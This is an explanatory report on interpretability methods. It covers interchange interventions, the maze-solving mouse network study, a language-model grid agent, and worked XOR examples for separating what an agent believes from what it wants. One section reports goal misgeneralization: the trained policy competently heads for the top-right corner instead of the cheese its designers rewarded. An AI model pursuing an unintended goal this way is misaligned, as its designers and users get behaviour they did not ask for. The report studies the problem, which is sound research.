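# Telling goal variables from belief variables by interchange intervention

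## The question and the terms it needs

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter copies the value of an internal variable from one run of a computing system into another and observes what changes. Researchers mostly do this to neural networks, to find out what some part of a network represents. It is less clear whether the method can show that a variable encodes what an agent wants rather than what it believes.

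Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. Someone changes a few numbers inside the network, and the mouse now heads for an empty corner. The change may have altered what the mouse wants, so that it now wants to be in the corner. Or the mouse may want cheese as much as before, and the change altered where it believes the cheese is. The new route is equally consistent with both explanations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a real network in roughly this way in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

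### How a swap works

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In the maze example, the input numbers describe a picture of the maze and the output numbers give the probability of each possible move. The network computes the output in a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights fixed by training, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are the network's activations, and one complete run from input to output is a forward pass. The weights are the same in every pass, so any information about a particular maze must be in the activations, which change with the input.

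An interchange intervention needs two inputs, such as one maze with the cheese at the top left and another with the cheese at the bottom right.

1. Run the network on the first maze and note what it does. This is the base run.
2. Run it on the second maze, and record the activations at the place under study. This is the source run.
3. Start the base run again. When the computation reaches that place, overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones.
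4. Let the base run finish. Everything that depends on the overwritten place now works from the source value, and everything else still works from the first maze.
5. Compare the result with a prediction made beforehand.

The same operation is also called "activation patching" or "resampling ablation" (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). A borrowed value is easier to interpret than an invented number typed in at step 3, because the network actually produces the borrowed value on some input, and that input suggests what it should mean. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues 2023) formally defines the inserted value as the one the variable would have had if the network had received the source input.

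An easier method is to train a small second model, called a probe, to read a quantity off the activations. If the probe can recover the position of the cheese, then the activations encode that position, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network built so that some of what a probe can read from it has no effect on the output. A swap avoids this particular mistake, because overwriting a variable the network doesn't use leaves the output unchanged.

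### Predictions, maps and scores

Step 5 requires a prediction, which has to come from a hypothesis about what the network computes. A high-level causal model is such a hypothesis, made precise enough to run. It consists of a few named variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Their model first computes a partial sum, *S* = *x* + *y*, and then outputs *S* + *z*. On the base input 1, 2, 3, it outputs 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the partial sum is 9. Setting *S* to 9 in the base run makes the model output 9 + 3 = 12. If the network works the same way, and the experimenter has found where it stores *S*, the same swap in the network should also give 12.

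A result of 12 would be weaker evidence than it looks. The source exceeds the base by three in every position, so a place that held *y* + *z*, or *x* + *z*, would give 12 as well. This pair of inputs reveals how many of the numbers the place carries and not which ones. A less regular source, such as 4, 7, 9, separates all the possibilities:

| What the chosen place carries | Output after the swap, source 4, 5, 6 | Output after the swap, source 4, 7, 9 |
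|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 9 | 9 |
| *y* | 9 | 11 |
| *z* | 9 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 17 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 20 |

The example only illustrates the arithmetic. The full test in the 2021 paper requires the network and the model to agree on every pair of inputs.

To locate where a network keeps *S*, the experimenter has to choose an alignment map, the rule that assigns parts of the activations to variables of the high-level model. The simplest map is a list that assigns, for example, forty neurons to *S* and ten others to *z*. Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons that also have other roles. In that case the map first converts the whole layer to new coordinates, usually by a rotation, and assigns some of those coordinates to *S*. The experimenter swaps those coordinates, converts everything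 back into ordinary activations and lets the run continue. It matters a great deal how much freedom the map is allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some sufficiently complicated map will match the two. They also got perfect scores on a language task from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

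Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network does what the high-level model predicts for the same swap. It can differ from ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs that answers correctly on all four combinations but scores only 81.25%. Four base inputs, four source inputs and two variables to swap make 32 swaps, and six of them come out wrong. Even this score is slightly inflated, because in eight of the 32 swaps the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and a network that answers correctly cannot fail. On the other 24 swaps, the network scores 75%.

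Real networks are messier than this. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it could add three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, each between 1 and 10, without error. They then scored rival high-level models at each layer. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the finished sum by layer 11. In between, the high-level model that adds *x* and *y* first scored better than those that start with another pair, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and has no access to *z* when it processes *y*. That model's score was still imperfect, and the researchers concluded that the network holds different quantities for different inputs.

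One model, whose single intermediate variable is the complete sum, did score perfectly at every layer. But this is weak evidence for that model. If the intervention copies enough of a layer to carry everything the answer depends on, the network will give the source run's answer, however it adds. A high score is good evidence only when the model could easily have failed.

### Wants and beliefs

The system in the addition example has no goals, but a high-level model of an agent needs separate variables for beliefs and goals. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives a simple reason for distinguishing them in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system that represents a dangerous outcome, such as a war, might believe that the war has broken out, which may well be correct, or it might have the war as a goal. Finding the concept of war active inside the system does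 not show which is the case. An engineer who deleted the representation would leave the system ignorant of a war in the first case and remove a dangerous aim in the second.

On the usual account, belief and desire are both attitudes to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Someone who believes that the cheese is in the corner takes that proposition to be true, while someone who desires that they have the cheese wants that proposition to be true. Both attitudes come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of it. Utility is the corresponding number for desire, so rain has a higher utility than no rain for someone who prefers rain. Chalmers notes that utility has no obvious absolute scale, and it may represent only preferences between outcomes.

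An agent does what it believes will bring about what it desires. Numerically, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its credence in that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.

A mouse gives up a guaranteed nut to enter a tunnel that may hold cheese. If an empty tunnel has zero utility, we can infer only that the mouse's credence in the cheese, multiplied by the utility of cheese, exceeds the utility of the nut. The mouse could have a credence of 0.9 and value the cheese at two nuts, or a credence of 0.3 and value it at five.

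Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, shows how far such trade-offs can go without constraints. An animal screams at the sight of an eagle. Perhaps it wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle drop dead. Bennett calls this explanation absurd and asks for a principled reason to reject it. It helps that an animal's beliefs must depend on what it can detect in its surroundings, and that its basic desires mostly stay the same, except for changes with a visible cause, as when a hungry animal has just eaten. An observer can therefore check a guess about what the animal wants against its later behavior. Philosophers call the general task of working out an agent's attitudes from the outside facts radical interpretation. An experimenter studying a network, unlike Bennett's observer, can also change one thing inside it at a time.

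Swapping activations between runs can reveal a want only if it varies from run to run. Chalmers distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. If a maze network always wants cheese, its weights may contain that want entirely. Every source run then has the same want as the base run, so swapping activations won't change it.

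According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire ties it to action. On a crude version, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, which would mean that people who stutter desire to stutter. On a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This version mirrors the principle about action above, but it has a known problem. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and that belief causes the player to serve that way, even though the player doesn't want a double fault. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, attention or learning from reward. A swap whose only measured result is the mouse's next move bears on the action theory but provides little evidence about the others.

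### Goals and beliefs without minds

This report uses "goal" and "belief" in a functional sense, to describe the job a state does in a system. A belief variable is an internal variable that encodes how the agent takes the world to be. A goal variable is one that encodes what the agent is trying to bring about. Many people will object that a maze network has no beliefs or desires because it has no mind. They may be right, but neither definition requires the agent to feel or understand anything. Chalmers prefers to speak of a system's "models" and "goals" for much the same reason, and in a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

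Smolin and Wilder (2026) show how much one can do with the functional sense alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they set aside what belief really is and asked whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict the models' behavior. They asked each model sixteen differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In the medical domain, the questions concerned whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease, as a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

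Bennett's problem remains here. In many of the questions, Smolin and Wilder told the model what was at stake, for instance how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. In those questions they supplied the desire themselves and inferred only the belief. Their number also summarizes the model's behavior and need not correspond to any one place in the network, whereas an interchange intervention needs a specific place to copy from.

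Chalmers's simplest example of a system with goals in this thin sense is a thermostat, which represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. When the room reaches 70, the heating is off. If we then copy in the temperature reading from a thermostat in a colder room, the heating comes on. It also comes on if we instead leave the reading alone and copy in the setting from a thermostat turned up to 80. The first swap changes the room temperature the thermostat represents and the second changes the temperature it aims at, but both have the same effect on the heating.

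## Why moving a target's location does not settle the matter

Swaps in a thermostat are easy to interpret because its designer decided which part holds the temperature reading and which holds the setting. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, so an experimenter who swaps a variable and sees the agent take a different route still has to work out whether that variable represents a goal or a belief. The maze-solving mouse is an early example of this problem, and the researchers who studied it soon argued about it with a reader.

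### A mouse with two destinations

Mini and colleagues took the network from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who had trained fifteen such networks by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward. The only reward was for reaching the cheese. The network has about 3.5 million parameters and fifteen convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It has no memory, so it has to locate the cheese afresh from every picture of the maze.

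The fifteen networks differed in where the cheese could appear during training. For the network that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They then tested it on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse, which starts at the bottom left, sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an aim its designers did not intend.

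The informative mazes are those with a fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. In about 5,200 such mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would, with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner, few steps from the fork, and close to the fork in a straight line. The link with straight-line distance is odd, since the mouse has to walk around the walls. They inferred that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

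Moving the cheese changes both where the mouse would have to go to get it and how likely the mouse is to try, which matters for the swaps that follow.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each channel has roughly the same layout as the picture, so the numbers at its top left depend mostly on the top left of the maze. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team inspected all 128 channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese in this way.

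To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which they call resampling. They copied the eleven channels into the base run from a source run in a different maze, usually with quite different walls, and left the other 117 channels alone. If the eleven channels affect the mouse only through the position of the cheese, a source maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's behavior unchanged, whatever the walls look like. A source maze with the cheese somewhere else may change it.

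They did this in 200 mazes and checked the mouse's most likely action at the fork. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% is a useful control because those swaps also put activations from another maze into the base run, so they show how much the mouse's behavior changes for reasons unrelated to the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also carry a little information about something else. Nobody should expect the 40% to be 100%, because two cheese positions often require the same move at the fork, and sometimes the mouse is going to the corner anyway. In the individual mazes that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse went to the borrowed location when that location was near the top right. When it was at the bottom right, the mouse mostly ignored it and went to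 the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner.

A second measurement gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, the team calculated how much the swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over all open squares, and repeated the test with eleven other channels picked at random.

| Channels swapped | Source has cheese in the same place | Source has cheese in a random place |
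|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the cheese's position matters less than their hypothesis would predict. They suggest that they may have picked channels that are unusually influential in general, and that averaging over every square can hide a large change at a few important ones. The second suggestion fits the results at the fork, where the cheese's position made a much larger difference.

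### Steering by hand

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, suspected that moving the positive numbers in channel 55 would change where the mouse went. The team set a single activation in that channel to +5.5 and let the rest of the forward pass run normally. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed only one of 32,768 numbers, but +5.5 is far above the channel's usual value at the cheese, which is around 0.6. The edit worked better for places near the route to the top-right corner than for places far from it.

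Mini and colleagues then compared this edit with moving the cheese itself. They removed the cheese from the maze, chose a target square, and calculated the probability of each step on the direct route to it. The score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which makes long and short routes comparable. Averaged over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all eleven channels. These scores are per-step averages, not rates of reaching the target. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still reach the target eventually.

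Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The team concluded that other parts of the network, which they had not found, must also track the cheese.

They made this comparison to see how much of the mechanism they had found, but it also bears on what the channels mean. Moving a piece of cheese in front of a mouse changes both where the mouse believes the cheese is and where the mouse is heading, but it doesn't normally change how much the mouse likes cheese. If editing channel 55 is a weaker version of moving the cheese, the simplest description of the edit is that it gives the mouse a false belief. But an edit that directly changed the mouse's destination would look like a weaker version too.

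In another experiment, the team came closer to testing a want against a belief. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with it absent, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took in that maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

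Mini and colleagues reported in March 2023, in the post that first described the project, that adding the vector did very little, and that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Both results count against the idea that subtracting the vector removes the mouse's desire for cheese. If it did, adding the vector should make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, and a vector from one maze should work in any other. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular place, while adding it makes no difference to a mouse that can already detect the cheese. In several mazes, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaved just like a mouse in a maze with no cheese, though in a few it did not.

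I would be too quick to call this a win for belief, however.

A state that meant "go to this square" would also be tied to one place, and removing it would also make the mouse walk past the cheese. Adding it might do little to a mouse already on its way there. The experiment is evidence against the state being a general appetite for cheese, but it doesn't distinguish a belief about a place from an intention to go there.

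Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that a path led to the corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse go further toward the corner, but subtracting it had no clear effect. They suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises that priority. But the two mazes had different walls, so the vector might instead make the network represent a path that isn't there.

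### The argument about channel 55

In their paper, Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as goal representations, and say that to their knowledge nobody had pinpointed such representations in a trained policy network before. The term "goal representation" is ambiguous because "the goal" is also the ordinary name for the target square in maze research, so the channels could just represent where the cheese is. Their earlier post fits this weaker meaning. It describes the channels as inputs that affect goal-oriented circuits "basically by passing messages about where the cheese is".

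A commenter on the post asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter thought the belief was at least as likely, because the team had identified the channel by moving the cheese, which would most obviously change the mouse's belief about where it is.

Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's position, but they seem to set off different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. There is some evidence for this. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels were a neutral record of the cheese's position, one might expect them to be interchangeable. But these differences don't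 rule out a belief, because one belief can feed into several routines. My belief that it is raining affects both whether I take an umbrella and whether I water the garden.

 Grietzer's own description of each channel, as a "perceptual gate" to a computation that pursues cheese, puts the pursuit after the gate.

Another member of the team argued more broadly that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is counts as part of changing its motivation. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the network's computation that draws the mouse toward some region of the maze. The region moves with the cheese, if there is any. Motivation must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivated, so any one of them, examined closely, is likely to seem only to record where the cheese is and not to involve motivation.

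That last point is right, and we should not expect a want to look distinctive when examined closely. But the definition settles the dispute by making motivation broad enough to include the belief. By the same standard, a thermostat's temperature reading is part of its goal, because the reading helps determine when the heating comes on. This may not matter to people who only want to steer the mouse, but the definition doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a system is mistaken about the world or has the wrong goal.

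The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts and that changing a belief can redirect behavior, but proposed a different way to tell values from beliefs. It is hard to make a clever agent with complicated plans put the red balls in the blue basket, or pet all the cats, by editing its beliefs, because no dependable rule connects a state of its world model to such a whole class of behavior. If some part of the agent does allow this kind of control, the commenter would call that part its values. The classic example is a utility function, though the commenter noted that agents trained by reinforcement learning may not have one. The team member agreed that editing beliefs would not give control that scales, and said the project had other aims, mainly to understand how learned motivations are structured.

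The proposal is testable. An edit to a want should produce the same kind of outcome in many different environments, while an edit to a belief about one object's location should produce whatever that belief implies in each. By this standard, channel 55 does not look much like a value, since the edit specifies a place in the picture but not what the mouse should achieve there. However, some beliefs are general too. An agent that wants cheese, and comes to believe that filling the blue basket with red balls always produces cheese, will fill the basket in every environment it enters. Control over a broad class of behavior therefore does not prove that the edit changed a want. The test is also hard to apply in a maze, where the mouse can only move around.

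### The opposite label

Three years later, another team found a similar variable in a language model and called it a belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through a text grid. The letter A marked the agent's position, G marked the goal, and the instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible.

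They trained a probe to classify a cell as agent, goal, wall or open space from the cell's coordinates and the model's activations. The activations came from a middle layer, just before the model began its written reasoning. Classifying every cell this way produces a map of the grid, which they call a cognitive map. The probe classified roughly 70% of cells correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The maps were poor on walls and blurred around the agent and the goal, but the cell rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, including on the largest grids.

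Arghal and colleagues class all of this, including the goal's location, among the agent's beliefs about its environment. When a bad step would have been a good one on the decoded map, they treat it as a sign of mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. On average, 57.9% of the bad steps were of this kind.

If the map puts the goal two cells to the left of its real position and the agent heads there, the conclusion depends on whether the decoded location is labelled a belief or a destination. If it is a belief, the agent is trying to reach G and is wrong about where G is, whereas if it is a destination, the agent may know where G is and be going somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues can choose the first description because they assume the agent's aim is the one given in its instructions. This assumption is reasonable for a model that has just read them, but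 the agent did not always stick to its task. In grids with a key that opened nothing, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

There is also less evidence that this agent uses the decoded location. Averaged over grid sizes, its moves matched the best route on the real grid about 87% of the time and the best route on the decoded map about 82.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to their method of picking a single cell from a blurred map. They also swapped activations between runs on pairs of grids that had the agent or the goal in a different place and called for different moves. Swapping one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probe had read the map. Swapping every layer at once changed the move when done at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But, as in the addition example, a swap that copies everything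 the answer depends on gives little evidence about where the model keeps the goal's location or what role that location plays.

So there is better causal evidence for the mouse's channels, while the aim, which is in the instructions, is more clearly separate from the location in the language model's map. Each team labeled the location according to what it set out to study, not its results. Mini and colleagues were looking for goals, and Arghal and colleagues wanted to judge an agent's actions by its own view of the world.

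The swaps in the maze show that the eleven channels carry a location, usually the cheese's, and that later layers use it to choose the mouse's moves. Other parts of the network may also do this job. The swaps do not show whether the location is where the mouse believes the cheese is or where it is trying to go. Every source run came from a maze where cheese was the only object to seek. The mouse's preference for the cheese over the corner did vary, but it varied with the cheese's position, so a swap could change both. A mouse that registers where the cheese is and always goes to cheese would make the same moves after these swaps as a mouse that registers only where to go.

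## Writing rival hypotheses that predict different results

A mouse that believes the cheese is in the corner and a mouse that is simply heading for the corner can fit the same high-level model. The model has one variable, *T*. One rule copies the cheese's position into *T*, and another picks the next step toward *T*. One researcher may call *T* "where the mouse believes the cheese is" and another may call it "where the mouse is going". Because the rules are the same under either name, both researchers predict the same move after every swap, and no number of swaps will support one name over the other.

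*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected in 1976 to programmers giving parts of their programs names like "GOAL" and "UNDERSTAND". McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics, and advised calling the part "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements part of understanding.

A swap can distinguish two hypotheses only if they differ in what sets the variable or in what the network combines it with afterwards, not just in the variable's name. For example, a belief about where the cheese is should not depend on whether the mouse wants cheese, because the network combines the belief with that desire only later. A destination depends on both where the cheese is and whether the mouse wants it.

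### Cheese on one side and a bell on the other

Consider a mouse at a junction, with cheese on one side and a bell on the other. The mouse wants one of the two. Three quantities describe each run:

- The layout *l* is 0 if the cheese is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The bell is always on the other side.
- The want *w* is 0 if the mouse wants the cheese and 1 if it wants the bell.
- The action is 0 if the mouse turns left and 1 if it turns right.

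The action equals *l* XOR *w*, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. So the mouse turns left if it wants the cheese and the cheese is on the left, or if it wants the bell and the cheese is on the right. Otherwise it turns right. We assume for now that the experimenter can change the layout and the want separately, although this is harder than it sounds.

In the base run, written (0,0), the cheese is on the left, the mouse wants it, and the mouse turns left. The experimenter overwrites one place in the network with its value from a source run. This swap replaces *l* if the place holds a belief variable, and *w* if it holds a goal variable. A target-location variable holds the side the mouse is heading for, which is the computed value of *l* XOR *w*.

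| What the place holds | Source (1,0): cheese on the right, mouse wants cheese | Source (0,1): cheese on the left, mouse wants the bell | Source (1,1): cheese on the right, mouse wants the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief variable | right | left | right |
| Goal variable | left | right | right |
| Target-location variable | right | right | left |

Source (1,0) differs from the base run only in layout. A belief swap makes the mouse believe the cheese is on the right, and since it still wants cheese, it turns right. A goal swap gives it the desire for cheese it already had, so it still turns left. A target-location swap gives it the source mouse's destination, which is on the right, so it turns right.

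With source (0,1), the two mice differ only in what they want. A belief swap changes nothing, because both mice believe the cheese is on the left. A goal swap makes the mouse want the bell, which is on the right, so it turns right. The source mouse was heading right, toward the bell, so a target-location swap has the same effect.

Source (1,1) differs from the base in both goal and belief. After a belief swap, the base mouse still wants cheese but believes it is on the right, so it turns right. After a goal swap, it wants the bell and still believes the bell is on the right, so it also turns right. But the source mouse's target, the bell, is on the left, so a target-location swap leaves the base mouse turning left.

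The maze network of Mini and colleagues had only (1,0) sources, for which the belief variable and the target-location variable give the same result. Any two of the three columns would distinguish all three hypotheses.

Source (1,1) is especially useful because neither mouse turns right in its own run. If the swap makes the base mouse turn right, the swap can't just have passed on the source run's decision. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar result in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to state what a character believes a container holds. In one pair of runs, the base answer was "coffee" and the source answer was "tea". The researchers predicted that certain middle layers would hold only a pointer to a place in the story, such as the first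 drink mentioned. Copying that pointer into the base run should produce "beer", the first drink in the base story, although neither run gives that answer on its own. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently had this effect, while swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". The logic of the test is the same as with the mice, although the beliefs here belong to the characters rather than the model.

Arghal and colleagues also swapped activations between runs that called for the same move, as a control to check that swapping does not disrupt the model. The move stayed the same in all 144 cases. The agent's task never varied in their grids, so no hypothesis predicted a change. In the cheese-and-bell case, an unchanged move with source (1,1) would count against both a belief variable and a goal variable.

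### Hypotheses missing from the table

These three hypotheses don't cover every possibility. A place that holds both the layout and the want would also give right, right, left, because copying both copies everything that determines the decision. So would a place that holds the finished command to turn. A result that matches the target-location row therefore shows that the network has determined the direction by that point, or at least has all the information needed to do so.

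Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had a similar problem in *Mixing Mechanisms* and designed a new source run to solve it. They studied how language models look things up in a list. A model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to state what Tim loves. Just before it answers, its activations might carry a position (the fourth clause), a name (Tim), or a pointer to the word "tea". Most researchers favored the position hypothesis.

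In the source run, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. If the swap copies Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", which is in the second clause of the base list. If it copies her name, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the base list. If it copies a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie", and if the swap has no effect, it should give the original base answer, "tea". In lists of twenty entries, position almost alone determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Earlier support for the position view came from lists of two or three entries, where it does fit.

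However, "pie" is also the source run's own answer, so the swap might have copied the finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a source in which Ann loves cod, a word that is not in the base list. A copied answer would still produce "cod", but a copied pointer would have nothing in the base list to point to. At the layer they had been testing, the model did not answer "cod". One layer later it did, which rules out the explanation that the model never answers with a word missing from its list.

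The mouse experiment needs a similar extra source to distinguish a destination from a command to turn. Suppose the source mouse starts at the far right of the maze, beyond both objects, and wants the right-hand object, so it has to move left. After the swap, the base mouse will turn right if the destination was copied and left if the command was copied.

A network could also compute XOR in several other ways, and the intermediate steps may be neither beliefs nor wants. For example, it could work out whether the cheese is on the right and wanted, then whether the bell is on the right and wanted, and turn right if either is true. Swapping only the answer about the cheese would give right, left, left, which matches no row of the table. From a base run where the mouse wants the bell and the bell is on the right, the same swap would not change the action, since the mouse turns right anyway. By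 contrast, each of the three hypotheses in the table predicts the same pattern of changed and unchanged actions from all four possible base runs. This difference makes it worth running all four.

In practice, rival algorithms can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then tested two candidate algorithms, trying every group of neurons that might carry the intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they had 159 different perfect alignments with the network. In a wider set of small networks trained on logical functions, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment.

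Part of the remedy is to fix the alignment map before comparing hypotheses. Suppose a network records the layout in one place and the target location in another, and only the target location affects the turn. Overwriting the layout record then leaves the turn unchanged. The want can still be computed from the two records, since the mouse wants cheese exactly when they agree. Someone could therefore define "changing the layout" as overwriting the layout record and also recalculating the target location so that the want stays the same. That operation produces right, left, right, as a belief variable would.

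In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues work through a circuit with this structure. They accept that such a network implements the other model in a minimal sense, but argue that a mapping of this kind may explain little about how the network will behave on new inputs. A test of the three hypotheses should allow only plain overwriting and use the same kind of map for each.

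### Scoring the three hypotheses

Real swaps will not match any row perfectly. In an invented example, an experimenter makes 100 swaps with each kind of source, always into a base run where the mouse turns left. The mouse turns right in 80 of the swaps from (1,0), 10 from (0,1) and 75 from (1,1). A hypothesis is correct on each swap where the mouse turns in the predicted direction.

| Hypothesis | Source (1,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,1) | Accuracy over all swaps |
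|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief variable | 80% | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| Goal variable | 20% | 10% | 75% | 35% |
| Target-location variable | 80% | 10% | 25% | 38% |
| No effect on the action | 20% | 90% | 25% | 45% |

The belief variable clearly fits the results best. But an experimenter who used only source (1,0) would have found 80% for both the belief variable and the target-location variable, and could have reported either as a success.

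The last row is a useful baseline, the hypothesis that the place has no effect. It beats both losing hypotheses here, although the place clearly has an effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar result with their lists. They scored how closely predicted answer probabilities matched the actual ones, with 1 meaning identical. The position view scored 0.44 on average, lower than the 0.5 from spreading the probability evenly over every entry. A model that combined position, name and pointer scored 0.95.

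The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of swaps. Geiger and colleagues account for this in *Causal Abstraction* by including a probability distribution over the swaps in the formal definition. If 90% of the swaps in the invented experiment had come from (1,0), and 5% from each of the others, the target-location variable would have scored 74% and the belief variable 80%. The gap would have shrunk to six points even though the network was the same. It is better to report accuracy separately for each kind of source.

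An accuracy of 82% can overstate how often the place acts as a belief variable. Suppose that in each swap it acts purely as one of the three variables or does nothing, and that the shares are the same for every kind of source. The invented results then imply that it acts as a belief variable in 72.5% of swaps, a target-location variable in 7.5%, and a goal variable in 2.5%, and does nothing in 17.5%.

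The experimenter also has to decide beforehand what would count as a failed prediction. If source (0,1) had often made the mouse turn right, a defender of the belief hypothesis could reply that the swap was flawed because it must have copied some of the want as well as the belief. This may be true, but it needs evidence other than the unwelcome result.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the danger with an invented dialogue. Sofia is sure that *A* causes *B*, so she predicts that an intervention setting *B* to 5 will not change *A*. Omar does something that sets *B* to 5, but *A* changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* by accident and asks him to try again, changing only *B*. When he succeeds, she takes the result as confirmation. But she only counts attempts that leave *A* unchanged, so her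 prediction would have come true even if *B* caused *A*. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a circular reading of interventions, every model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every experiment.

### Which of the two is the belief?

In the cleanest possible result, one place would give right, left, right, another would give left, right, right, and each would do so from every base run. The experimenter would then have found two separate factors that the network combines to choose a direction, which is more than the maze experiments showed, but the labels "belief" and "want" would still come from the experimenter.

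XOR treats its two inputs alike, so the rule doesn't determine which one is the belief. It also doesn't determine what the values mean, because the pairs (*l*, *w*) and (1 − *l*, 1 − *w*) always give the same action. A mouse that believes the cheese is on the left and wants cheese turns left, and so does a mouse that believes the cheese is on the right and wants the bell. If we flip both values in every run, we get a second complete description that predicts the same table, but in which the mouse is always wrong about the layout and always wants the object we thought it didn't want.

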